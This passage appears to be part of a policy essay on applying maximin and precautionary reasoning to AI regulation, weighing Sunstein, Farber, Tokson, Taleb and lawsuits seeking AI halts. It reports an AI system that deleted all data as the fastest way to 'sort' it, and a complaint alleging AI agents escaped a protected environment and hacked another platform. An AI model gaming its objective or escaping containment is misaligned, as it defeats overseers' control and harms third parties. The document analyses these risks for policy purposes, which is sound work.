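Gardiner thought that climate change was a good candidate for maximin. The climate system is so complex that nobody has reliable probabilities for the size, timing and distribution of the damage, which may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would cost a lot in absolute terms, but he thought the world economy could manage it, especially compared with what climate change might cost. He made a similar claim about genetically modified crops, as the social theorist Jon Elster had about nuclear power in 1983. Elster thought that people facing uncertainty should act as if the worst will happen, as long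 as the best outcomes of their options are equally good.

Sunstein says that the examples of modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. He quotes Elster's remark that sun, wind and water were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options", and asks what probability judgement lay behind it. He says that the general ideas still hold, but treats the dated examples as a warning about applying the argument to particular cases. The warning is serious because a regulator who uses maximin still has to make forecasts, even without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Applying Rawls's conditions requires judging how bad the worst case is and what the alternatives are worth, and Elster's remark shows that a careful writer can misjudge the alternatives.

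Another critique, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation that it says match those intuitions better, and argues that such practices don't fall on a single scale from weak to strong. If this is correct, avoiding the worst case is only one of many ways to be careful, though it could still be the right one when Rawls's three conditions hold.

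### Is the argument trivial?

Critics can accept everything Rawls and Gardiner say and reply that it is obvious. Everyone already agrees that people should take a precaution against catastrophe when they care very little about what they give up for it. In Sunstein's example, people can remove a potentially catastrophic risk of unknown probability by paying $1, and they might as well pay it.

In another of Sunstein's examples, two options have the same best outcome, wonderful lives for everyone. The worst outcome of option A is wonderful lives for almost everyone and nearly wonderful lives for two people. The worst outcome of option B is horrible lives for everyone. Option A seems clearly better, even without a theory of decision-making. Sunstein says only that it "seems" better because the chooser doesn't know the probabilities and so can't rule out, for instance, that B would bring its best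 outcome in almost all circumstances and A only in a few.

Sunstein mostly accepts the objection as it applies to such cases, but replies that governments seldom face them. People usually disagree about a policy because eliminating the danger would be expensive or create other risks. He rejects Gardiner's view that the world can care little about the cost of preventing climate change. Nations that followed maximin would spend a great deal immediately, which he expects would make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty. A government that tried to eliminate every worst case in a pandemic might have to keep people at home day after day. Strict rules on genetically modified food might take away cheap nutrition from very poor people. Each further precaution may also achieve less, or cost more, than the one before it.

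The reply creates a new difficulty. If a precaution is almost free, maximin gives the right answer but is not needed to reach it. If the precaution is expensive, Rawls's argument no longer supports maximin, because it assumes that the chooser cares little about gains. Some writers on the environment would drop that condition and follow maximin even at high cost. Sunstein says this is, "to say the least", not obviously right.

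A precaution can cost enough to be disputed and still cost little compared with the catastrophe it might prevent. Sunstein's version of the rule is meant for such precautions. Even a rule that recommends only cheap precautions may be useful, since governments do not always take them. Sunstein's 2006 point that politicians put off precautions when the costs come before the benefits helps explain why.

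### Does maximin assume infinite risk aversion?

Economists raised a different objection soon after Rawls published his book. A risk-averse person will accept a lower expected gain in return for more safety. Most people are risk-averse to some degree, which is why they buy insurance for more than its expected payout. Kenneth Arrow, John Harsanyi and others argued that a person would choose maximin only if their risk aversion were infinite, meaning that no possible gain could make up for a slightly worse minimum. Richard Musgrave wrote in 1974 that infinite risk aversion was unlikely, because people may want to risk a lower minimum for a chance of larger gains even when a great deal is at stake.

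The invented case of the AI regulator shows why maximin implies infinite caution. Under maximin the regulator bans the system instead of testing it, because the worst result is a loss of 50 with the ban and 150 with testing. The ban therefore saves 100 if there is a catastrophe, but gives up at least 70 if there isn't. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the regulator would prefer the ban only by counting each unit of the extra loss about 70 times as heavily as a unit of the forgone gain. If the chance is one in a million, the weight would have to be about 700,000. Under maximin the regulator chooses the ban however small the chance becomes, so no finite weight would be enough to explain the choice.

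Sunstein presents the objection with even more extreme odds. Option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one that is just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing B because its worst outcome is slightly less bad than A's, but hardly anyone would think that choice sensible.

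Sunstein replies that this objection is standard but wrong. Critics make maximin look absurd by supplying probabilities, but its defenders recommend it only when there are none. A person who would give up anything to avoid a terrible outcome they know has a one in a million chance is extraordinarily risk-averse. If they have no idea how likely the outcome is, avoiding it doesn't show any particular attitude to risk, because they have no odds to overweight.

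The reply depends on the claim that Knightian uncertainty exists. Economists such as Milton Friedman denied this, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to outcomes.

Sunstein concedes that the objection to maximin has force when regulators know a danger is remote, even if they don't know its exact probability. Suppose they know only that the probability of a truly terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%. An agency that followed maximin without qualification might still have to eliminate the danger at enormous cost, although the chance of the outcome is at most one in 2,000. Maximin is therefore easier to defend when the range of possible probabilities is very wide.

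Part of the economists' complaint holds even without probabilities. A person who follows the unqualified maximin rule would give up an extra $1 billion in the best case to avoid losing an extra $1 in the worst case, and it seems unreasonable to do this every time. Sunstein shows in his reply that the critics have misdescribed the problem, but he still needs a limit on what a regulator should sacrifice.

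### Two questions to ask without probabilities

Sunstein would have regulators consider other methods before maximin, such as waiting for more information. The version of Circular A-4 (the White House's guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis) that applied until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that an agency often cannot calculate those costs because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

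An agency that doesn't know the probabilities may still be able to decide if it knows the range of possible costs and benefits. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting even at the low end of that range. Likewise, if some uses of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning them would be a mistake. The method fails when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap too much. For example, Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs run from zero to $900 billion, or as far as human extinction, and whose benefits run from zero to $2 trillion, with no probabilities for either.

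Sunstein also rejects the equal-probability rule. People who have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another have no reason to think them equally likely either, so he calls the assumption essentially arbitrary.

For cases that remain unsolved, Sunstein, crediting Elster, proposes that regulators ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin. His central claim is that regulators can often answer both questions even when they can't say how likely any outcome is.

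Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a cautious option, with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and a bolder one, with a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. A person following maximin takes the cautious option, because −5 is better than −6. Sunstein argues that whether this is sensible depends on what the numbers mean. If 15 is much better than 10, and people care little about the difference between −5 and −6, there is no strong reason to be cautious. If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive.

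Sunstein makes the same point with a regulatory example. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would at best bring net benefits of $2 billion a year and at worst a net loss of $10 million. An agency following maximin would ban it. Sunstein thinks an agency could reasonably allow it if a $10 million loss was not serious. The agency might even follow maximax and choose the option with the better best case, because the two options have similar downsides and allowing the technology has a far larger upside.

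Sunstein describes this as a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. Calculating the break-even probability makes it more exact. If the cautious and bolder options turn out badly in the same circumstances, the cautious option yields 5 less than the bolder one when things go well and 1 more when they go badly. It has the higher expected value only if the probability of the bad outcome is above 5/6, or about 83%. In the technology example, a ban would be worthwhile only if the bad outcome were more than 99.5% likely. But if the bolder option's worst outcome were −500 instead of −6, the cautious option would be better whenever the probability of the bad outcome was above 1%.

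The answers to Sunstein's two questions, the loss avoided and the gain given up, therefore determine the break-even probability. When the loss is enormous and the gain small, the break-even probability is very low and caution looks sensible. But a regulator who has no idea how likely the catastrophe is can't say whether its probability is above 1%. People who find the cautious option obviously right in the last example may be tacitly assuming that the chance of disaster is not much smaller than 1%.

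To answer these questions, the regulator also has to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank. The economist David Kelsey observed in 1993 that people often criticise maximin for demanding large sacrifices in return for small improvements. He argued that if a chooser can only rank outcomes, "large" and "small" have no meaning and the criticism is much weaker. Sunstein replies that decision-makers can often say how much better or worse an outcome is, though he admits that it may be hard, for example, to compare the catastrophic loss from a pandemic with the loss from huge spending to control it.

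### When there are many hazards

A precaution that looks affordable by itself may not be affordable as part of a general policy. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities are unknown. It also faces an equal number of hazards that have known probabilities, from 1% to 90%, and would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic. The society can eliminate any of these hazards, but only at a high cost.

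Under maximin, a badly informed society should spend heavily on every hazard that might be catastrophic. After dealing with even one, it might have nothing left for any other hazard, including one that is extremely bad and 90% likely to happen. Sunstein concludes that such a society could condemn itself to poverty and distress, or worse, just by following the rule.

The rule may not even help such a society decide where to start. Suppose that any one of 20 hazards could kill everyone and the society can afford to eliminate only five. Whichever five it chooses, the worst outcome is still that everyone dies, so the spending achieves nothing if judged by the worst outcome alone.

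Sunstein presents the example as a reason to consider the cost of following maximin, but it is also a reason to add up that cost across all hazards. A government that considers each hazard separately might approve 1,000 precautions because each takes only 0.1% of national income, even though together they would take all of it. The limited rule therefore works best when few hazards qualify, so it matters a great deal how strictly a government decides which threats are credible.

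What people choose is also evidence against the unqualified rule. In one of Sunstein's surveys of law students, 85.5% of 173 students rejected maximin. He cites other survey evidence that suggests some people treat unknown probabilities as equal, although he thinks they have no good reason to. Law students are an unusual group, and a majority can be wrong. Sunstein himself observes that people's intuitions show what they believe and may reveal little about what is rational to do.

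Sunstein draws indirect support from research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute goods and services. Most rejected Rawls's principle of favouring the least well-off, and most rejected simply maximising the average. They preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks it plausible that a sensible society would treat risks the same way, insisting on a minimum without always choosing the option with the best worst case.

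The comparison is suggestive, but dividing up goods is a different problem from choosing under uncertainty. Someone would also have to set the minimum. If the regulator in the invented AI case accepted no possible loss greater than 200, it would rule out permission and could choose testing for its larger benefits. A limit of 100 would leave only the ban.

### The 2024 conditions

Sunstein does not claim to prove that rationality requires maximin or forbids it. He offers advice for prudent regulators who face pure Knightian uncertainty. The rule makes most sense to him under these conditions:

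- The worst case under one course of action is much worse than the worst case under the alternative.
- The possible gains from the two courses of action are not hugely different.
- Following maximin does not bring extremely significant losses.

These conditions are looser than Rawls's because Sunstein's regulator may give up something valuable, as long as the loss is not extreme, whereas Rawls's chooser cares very little, if at all, about what they give up. This lets Sunstein avoid the charge of triviality, but it leaves his conditions vague. He does not say how much worse the worst case must be or how large a loss counts as extremely significant.

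In the invented AI case, the conditions lead to a different decision from plain maximin. Testing the system instead of permitting it reduces the worst loss from 1,000 to 150 and gives up at most 10, so all the conditions hold. Banning it instead of testing it reduces the worst loss by only another 100, and gives up 100 if the system is benign. The regulator would therefore have a good reason to require testing but no comparable reason to ban the system. If testing were impossible, a ban would reduce the worst loss by 950 compared with permission but give up as much as 110, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was too much.

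Much of the dispute over actual AI systems concerns their benefits. Sunstein writes that if governments eliminated the worst cases associated with AI, people would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A policy that gave up such large gains would probably fail his condition about losses, and might also fail the one about comparable gains. He tells regulators to look at the best cases as well as the worst. However, his remark is about eliminating the worst cases entirely, and a more modest precaution might preserve most of the gains.

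Sunstein admits that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases and that nothing in decision theory can specify the judgement regulators must make. Still, he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among such problems. He says these measures will help people sleep better at night, and he accepts ("well, so be it") that people may turn out to have taken too many precautions.

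This conclusion is more cautious than the argument leading up to it. The society with 1,000 hazards took too many precautions, and Sunstein took its poverty seriously. The two passages are consistent if he accepts excess only within limits, so that a society may spend too much on protection against a few genuine catastrophes but may not ruin itself. He does not say what those limits are. His preference for too much precaution over too little is a judgement about which mistake is more tolerable, and people who would have gained most from the technology may disagree.

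## The case for applying maximin to AI

Other writers argue more directly than Sunstein that maximin or strict precaution is appropriate for AI. The policies they support range from safety checks on the most powerful models to a halt in development. They discuss the danger at length but say much less about the condition that Rawls, Gardiner and Sunstein each attach to maximin, that avoiding the worst case should not mean sacrificing too much.

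### Tokson's argument for safety duties

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that governments should not restrict AI because of extinction risks that nobody can quantify. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments may regulate a danger without being able to measure it.
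2. Most AI experts believe that AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe.
3. The experts' estimates are rough, but they rest on evidence.
4. When a technology with uncertain costs and benefits creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the option with the best worst outcome.
5. Governments should therefore regulate AI now, instead of leaving it alone or waiting for better figures.

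Few people would dispute that governments may act on a danger they cannot measure. Tokson points out that they have done so with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. These precedents show that a government may act, but they do not establish a duty to do so.

Tokson relies on a survey to gauge the size of the risk. By his account, a majority of the AI experts surveyed put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He argues that the experts have a basis for these estimates. Most extinction scenarios have three parts: developers build an AI more capable than people, its goals conflict with human interests, and humanity does not survive the conflict. Each part has precedents. Programs already beat people at chess and Go. An AI system trained for speed in sorting data learned to delete it all, since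 that was the quickest method. Other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

Tokson gives no figures, and the answer depends heavily on them. Three estimates of 50% give a 12.5% chance of extinction, while three estimates of 10% give 0.1%. The method also makes his appeal to maximin awkward, because a regulator who trusted the answer could calculate an expected value and would not need maximin. On the most charitable reading, the evidence shows that the danger is realistic, as Gardiner required, but does not establish its probability.

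Tokson's conclusion is milder than the rule he draws it from. He supports California's SB 1047, which he calls "a small step in the right direction". The bill would have required developers to assess whether a powerful model could cause or help cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and to take reasonable care to prevent it (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it thirteen days after Tokson's article appeared.

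Strict maximin does not favour a bill like this. If AI could still kill everyone after developers had taken reasonable care, the worst outcome is the same with the bill as without it, and maximin ranks the two equally. If a ban would remove the danger, maximin favours the ban. Tokson avoids this result because he compares regulation only with doing nothing and with waiting. The natural case for safety duties is that they make a catastrophe less likely with modest drawbacks, but this requires at least a rough judgement about probability.

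Safety duties probably meet Sunstein's condition about losses, since developers could keep building and selling their models. But Tokson does not estimate the cost, and he concedes that regulation might be unjustified if it impeded benefits that outweighed AI's harms. Even the cost of SB 1047 was disputed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would discourage innovation and make AI too risky a business in the state.

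### Farber's weighted maximin

Daniel Farber, a legal scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe so unprecedented that its likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify (*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, 2022). He calls maximin a "blunt tool", particularly when precaution is very expensive or means giving up large opportunities. His alternative, the α-precautionary principle (*Uncertainty*, 2012), gives weight to the best case as well as the worst and can justify precaution short of a ban.

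It is the Hurwicz rule applied to models of the danger instead of single outcomes. With α as the weight on the worst model, each policy scores

α × (expected value in the worst model) + (1 − α) × (expected value in the best model).

Farber supposes that experts have several models, each with its own probabilities, and that nobody knows which is right. The regulator can then calculate an expected value under each model without estimating how likely each model is to be correct.

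In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% under one model and 10% under another. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and AI without a catastrophe would bring benefits of $100 trillion. Safety duties would halve the chance of catastrophe in both models and reduce the benefits to $95 trillion. Halting AI would eliminate both the risk and the benefits.

| Expected value, $ trillion (invented) | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
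|---|---:|---:|
| No new rules | 98.9 | −10.0 |
| Safety duties | 94.5 | 40.3 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Safety duties score higher than no new rules if α is above about 8%, and they score higher than a halt whatever α is, even when α is 1 and the regulator considers only the pessimistic model. Maximin applied to single outcomes would choose the halt, because a catastrophe remains possible under the safety duties. Farber's method takes into account that the duties make a catastrophe less likely, so it can support the conclusion Tokson wanted.

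The answer depends heavily on how pessimistic the worst model is. If that model put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and safety duties cut this to 25%, the duties would have an expected value of about −$179 trillion under it, and a halt would score highest for any α above about 35%.

Farber wants officials to ask what the best plausible case is, what the worst case worth considering is, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. He thinks that politicians and the public can understand these questions, and that elected or appointed officials should answer them openly instead of leaving the value judgements hidden in experts' technical analysis. But he has no formula for choosing α, the degree of pessimism. An official who decides that a worst case is "worth considering" is also judging how likely it is.

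For climate change, Farber finds that the choice of α, the weight on the worst case, hardly matters. He supposes a worst case of a $1,000 trillion loss, a best case of a $1 trillion benefit from warming, and a regulator optimistic enough to set α at 0.01. Doing nothing still counts as a loss of about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1). He is less cautious about nanotechnology, which might bring new cancer treatments and clean water as well as poorly understood harms to health. Because the best case is so good, he would let research continue but restrict uses that expose the public until more is known.

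On many accounts, AI's worst case is as bad as climate change's and its best case is at least as good as nanotechnology's, so the choice of α matters a great deal. If the best case in Farber's climate calculation were a benefit of $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the same optimistic regulator would count doing nothing as a gain of $89 trillion.

Farber also recommends robust decision making, a method from the American research organisation RAND. Analysts run a computer model of a policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, look for the conditions in which the policy fails, revise it to cope with them, and run the model again. They aim for a policy that performs well across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Climate scientists have physical models for this, but a regulator of AI would first need a model of how safety rules affect systems that nobody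 has built yet.

Farber's weighted rule does not need a separate condition about losses, because forgone benefits already lower a precaution's score. The regulator still has to estimate those benefits, and a halt scores badly in the invented example partly because the benefits of AI are assumed to be large.

### A duty under international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, although existing rules such as the European Union's AI Act do not directly address that risk.

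Druzin and colleagues start from the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. States first applied it to the environment and later to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues would extend it to AI because its original purpose included protecting human life. They think the alarm among AI experts is enough to show a threat of "serious or irreversible damage".

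Removing an excuse for delay does not impose a duty to act, so Druzin and colleagues look to the courts for that duty. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by the seabed contractors they sponsor, even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights invoked the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), when it found that Romania had failed to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

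Druzin and colleagues then add the right to life, which they argue requires states to take steps to prevent deaths caused by private companies as well as by their own officials. Human rights law is also of practical use to them because international tribunals already have the power to hear complaints under it.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that other rulings point the opposite way. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues accept that such a reversal still lacks enough international support, but they think it is logical for AI. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the potential adverse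 effects. Applied literally, that standard could block almost every advanced model.

The rulings better support a duty to investigate the danger and cooperate with other states than a duty to restrict AI. Druzin and colleagues could still rely on the weaker claim that the principle permits restrictions even if it does not require them. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in 2001 that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists. A state that restricted AI could use a similar defence if its trading partners objected.

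International law sets only a loose limit on the cost of precaution. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, but Druzin and colleagues stress that this does not mean a cost-benefit test. A measure can achieve its aim at the lowest possible cost even if the aim is not worth that cost. In support, they cite the 2005 version of Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle, which lacks the condition about losses that he added later. The right to life does not settle how much precaution is justified either, because AI may save lives. Druzin and colleagues themselves note that UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

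### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam made a more mathematical case for strict precaution in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing, and Taleb and his co-authors call this kind of loss ruin. Someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

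If the chance of ruin in each round is *p*, and the rounds are independent, the chance of ruin within *n* rounds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 1% risk of ruin per round gives a total risk of about 10% over 10 rounds, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. At 0.1% per round, the total reaches 63% after about 1,000 rounds. Any fixed risk above zero leads to ruin eventually, so a regulator can use this argument without knowing the risk per round. It therefore seems well suited to Knightian uncertainty.

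Taleb and his co-authors reserve the argument for harms that could spread through a whole system and end in something like human extinction. They applied it to genetically modified organisms, which can reproduce and spread, but generally not to nuclear power, because they regarded its accidents as local. AI might qualify if a system could copy itself beyond anyone's control. Each new, more capable model would then count as a round.

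But the risk from AI may not stay fixed. If the first model carried a 1% risk and developers learned enough to halve it with each new model, the total chance of ruin would stay below about 2% however many models they built. If the risk grew with each model, ruin would come sooner than the formula predicts. The argument therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows, and a regulator who doesn't know the probabilities cannot easily tell.

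Taleb and his co-authors do not accept a condition about losses. They treat the harm of ruin as effectively infinite, so no benefit can make up for it. This gives a clear answer only if the alternative carries no risk of ruin. Suppose that a society without AI faced a 0.1% risk each year of a pandemic that killed everyone, and that AI could have prevented it. The society would have a nearly 10% chance of dying out within a century. Giving up AI would expose it to ruin too, and the argument does not determine which danger to accept.

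### From precaution to a halt

The best-known calls for a halt in 2025 added different premises. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with methods like today's. People who believe this can support a halt without maximin, because they don't consider the catastrophe uncertain. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published that October, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it. The first condition put the burden of proof on developers.

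Public consent also matters to supporters of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), about two-thirds of voters in a September poll supported the bill. Such a poll is evidence about which risks people are willing to accept, but not about how large those risks are.

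American states and nonprofits took the argument to court in 2026. Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Both demands are for conditional halts, and the eight states' demand would put the burden of proof on the developer.

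Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went further on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The companies could apparently keep their existing products.

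Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), named after the first plaintiff, opens with several claims that could take the argument from safety duties to a halt:

- Harm has already begun. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform.
- The companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and the danger will grow as the systems become more capable.
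- The companies' own leaders think the danger is high. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.
- The loss may be too large to insure. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits also warn that people could permanently lose control of AI, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If they are right, AI poses a risk of ruin, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

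The claim about control matters most because, if no safeguard works, the kind of safety duties Tokson supports would achieve little, and the choice is between continuing and stopping. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the plaintiffs tend to confuse an incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it. People cannot fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but they use them because they can test, limit and monitor the risks. The July escape shows that safeguards can fail, but it does not show that better ones are impossible. The plaintiffs can answer that an unreliable safeguard is not good enough if a single failure could be irreversible.

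Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" helps the plaintiffs in a different way. A regulator who accepted that chance of disaster would not face Knightian uncertainty and could defend drastic measures by expected value alone. But "really, really badly" need not mean extinction, and the estimate is one person's.

None of these claims addresses what society would lose from a halt. People would keep the benefits of products already on the market, but society would give up whatever more capable systems could bring, which may be the larger part of the gains Sunstein expects from AI. The order would also bind only five groups of developers, so it might not prevent the worst case if others kept going. A short halt would fit Sunstein's condition more easily. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional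 safeguards, so at least one developer considered a temporary pause bearable. Under the eight states' proposal, the halt would last until OpenAI could show that its self-improving models were aligned, and it would be permanent if OpenAI never could.

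## The case for always using probabilities

Some economists and legal scholars think that a regulator never has to choose without probabilities. They argue that anyone who makes a decision implicitly relies on a probability, so a regulator should state that probability and calculate an expected value. If they are right, maximin has no proper use, because Rawls, Gardiner and Sunstein recommend it only to people who cannot say how likely the outcomes are.

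### Inferring probabilities from choices

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1976. He followed Leonard Savage, who treated a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something. An observer can infer that probability from the person's choices, even without known odds or past records. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI system causes a major power cut this year. Someone who will pay $5 for the ticket but not $6 is acting as if the chance were between 5% and 6%, even if they say they have no idea. Savage proved that people whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behave as if they had a probability for every event.

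*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) applies this reasoning to everyday risks and then to government agencies. New Yorkers may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work. They would surely stay at home if they thought the chance was more than negligible.

People's choices do not always fit Savage's theory. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with red and black in unknown proportions. When drawing red wins a prize, many people prefer the known urn, as if red had less than a 50% chance in the other one. When drawing black wins the prize, they still prefer the known urn. Red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance, so no single probability explains both choices. Savage's defenders reply that these people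 are inconsistent and ought to change their minds.

### The Dutch book argument

The Dutch book argument is meant to show that such inconsistency costs money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Suppose an official puts the chance of a major AI accident this year at 30% and the chance of no accident at 80%. The official should be willing to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is an accident, and $80 for one that pays $100 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the official spends $110 to get back $100. If the two figures were 30% and 60%, the official should be willing to sell both tickets for $90, and would then have to pay out $100. The official avoids a certain loss only if the two probabilities add up to 100%.

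But the official can also refuse to bet, or bet only at very favourable prices. Suppose the official thinks the chance of an accident is somewhere between 10% and 60%. They might pay up to $10 for the accident ticket and sell it for no less than $60, and pay up to $40 for the other ticket and sell it for no less than $90. A bookmaker who sold the official both tickets would receive at most $50 and owe $100, and one who bought both would pay at least $150 to collect $100. So nobody can make a Dutch book against the official, even though the official has no exact probability.

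Phillips-Robins admits that many commentators find it far-fetched that a rational person must take one side of every bet. He replies that regulators, unlike gamblers, can't walk away. Doing nothing about a danger is also a choice, and it implies a bet on how the costs and benefits will turn out. If regulators choose wrongly, he writes, "reality will make a book against them".

That stretches the argument too far. A Dutch book costs its victim money whatever happens, but a regulator who permits a system that turns out to be dangerous has lost an ordinary bet, as people with consistent probabilities often do. Having to choose one of three policies is also much less demanding than having to name a price for every ticket.

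### Dogs, an urn and Norway in the year 3000

Sunstein accepts that an observer can infer probabilities from choices, but denies that this rules out uncertainty. An observer could calculate probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but that wouldn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty. Sunstein also imagines an urn of 250 balls, in which a blue ball wins $1,000 and a green one loses $1,000. Someone who doesn't know the proportions can still agree to draw, but their decision is no evidence of what is in the urn.

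Sunstein then asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who take probabilities from past frequencies have no past cases to count. Bayesians start from a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, but Sunstein doubts that they have any basis for an answer either.

Jon Elster similarly argued that an interviewer could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would think of acting on the number. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule conclude that, under such uncertainty, maximin and maximax are equally rational and the choice between them is arbitrary.

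Phillips-Robins answers that if some estimate is unavoidable, officials should try to make a better one. Unlike the political scientist, who is guessing on the spot, an agency can work systematically, allow for known biases and revise its estimates as it learns. The same biases can also affect the intuitions behind precautionary rules.

Sunstein and Elster have the stronger argument about whether uncertainty exists. A number given under pressure is evidence about the person who gives it, and may be no evidence about Norway or AI. Phillips-Robins is right on the narrower point that some policies make sense only if a catastrophe is more likely than a certain figure. A regulator can calculate and publish that figure without claiming to know the real probability. The dispute also covers fewer cases than the examples suggest. Sunstein calls pure Knightian uncertainty "pretty rare" and thinks regulators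 can often give at least a range, though he adds that exotic cases do arise and that people are living with some of them now.

### Cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes

Phillips-Robins worries more about neglect of catastrophic risks than about panic over them. In 2022 he knew of no public cost-benefit analysis of a regulation that tried to value the prevention of pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile AI. He adds that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. He wanted the White House to make agencies report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with experts' estimates of each one's likelihood and severity, and to apply cost-benefit analysis to policies that affect those risks.

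He prefers this to a precautionary rule partly because such a rule gives officials too little guidance. Policies against pandemics, like safety duties for AI developers, leave the worst case possible, so maximin can't rank them. There are many proposals, some incompatible, and not enough money for all of them. He also thinks cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched in American government that trying to replace it is probably futile.

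His other argument concerns Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic. An agency might tolerate a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant but not a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen will leak from a laboratory. It needs probabilities to set such thresholds, and Phillips-Robins thinks that an agency with probabilities might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. That doesn't follow, because an agency may be confident that a risk is above 0.01% without knowing whether it is 1% or 20%. It may need a more precise estimate to calculate which policy has the highest expected value.

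### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis needs less information. The analyst calculates the break-even probability, and the regulator then judges only whether the real probability is higher or lower. In the invented choice between permitting an AI system, testing it and banning it, suppose that the system can only be benign or catastrophic. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected values are:

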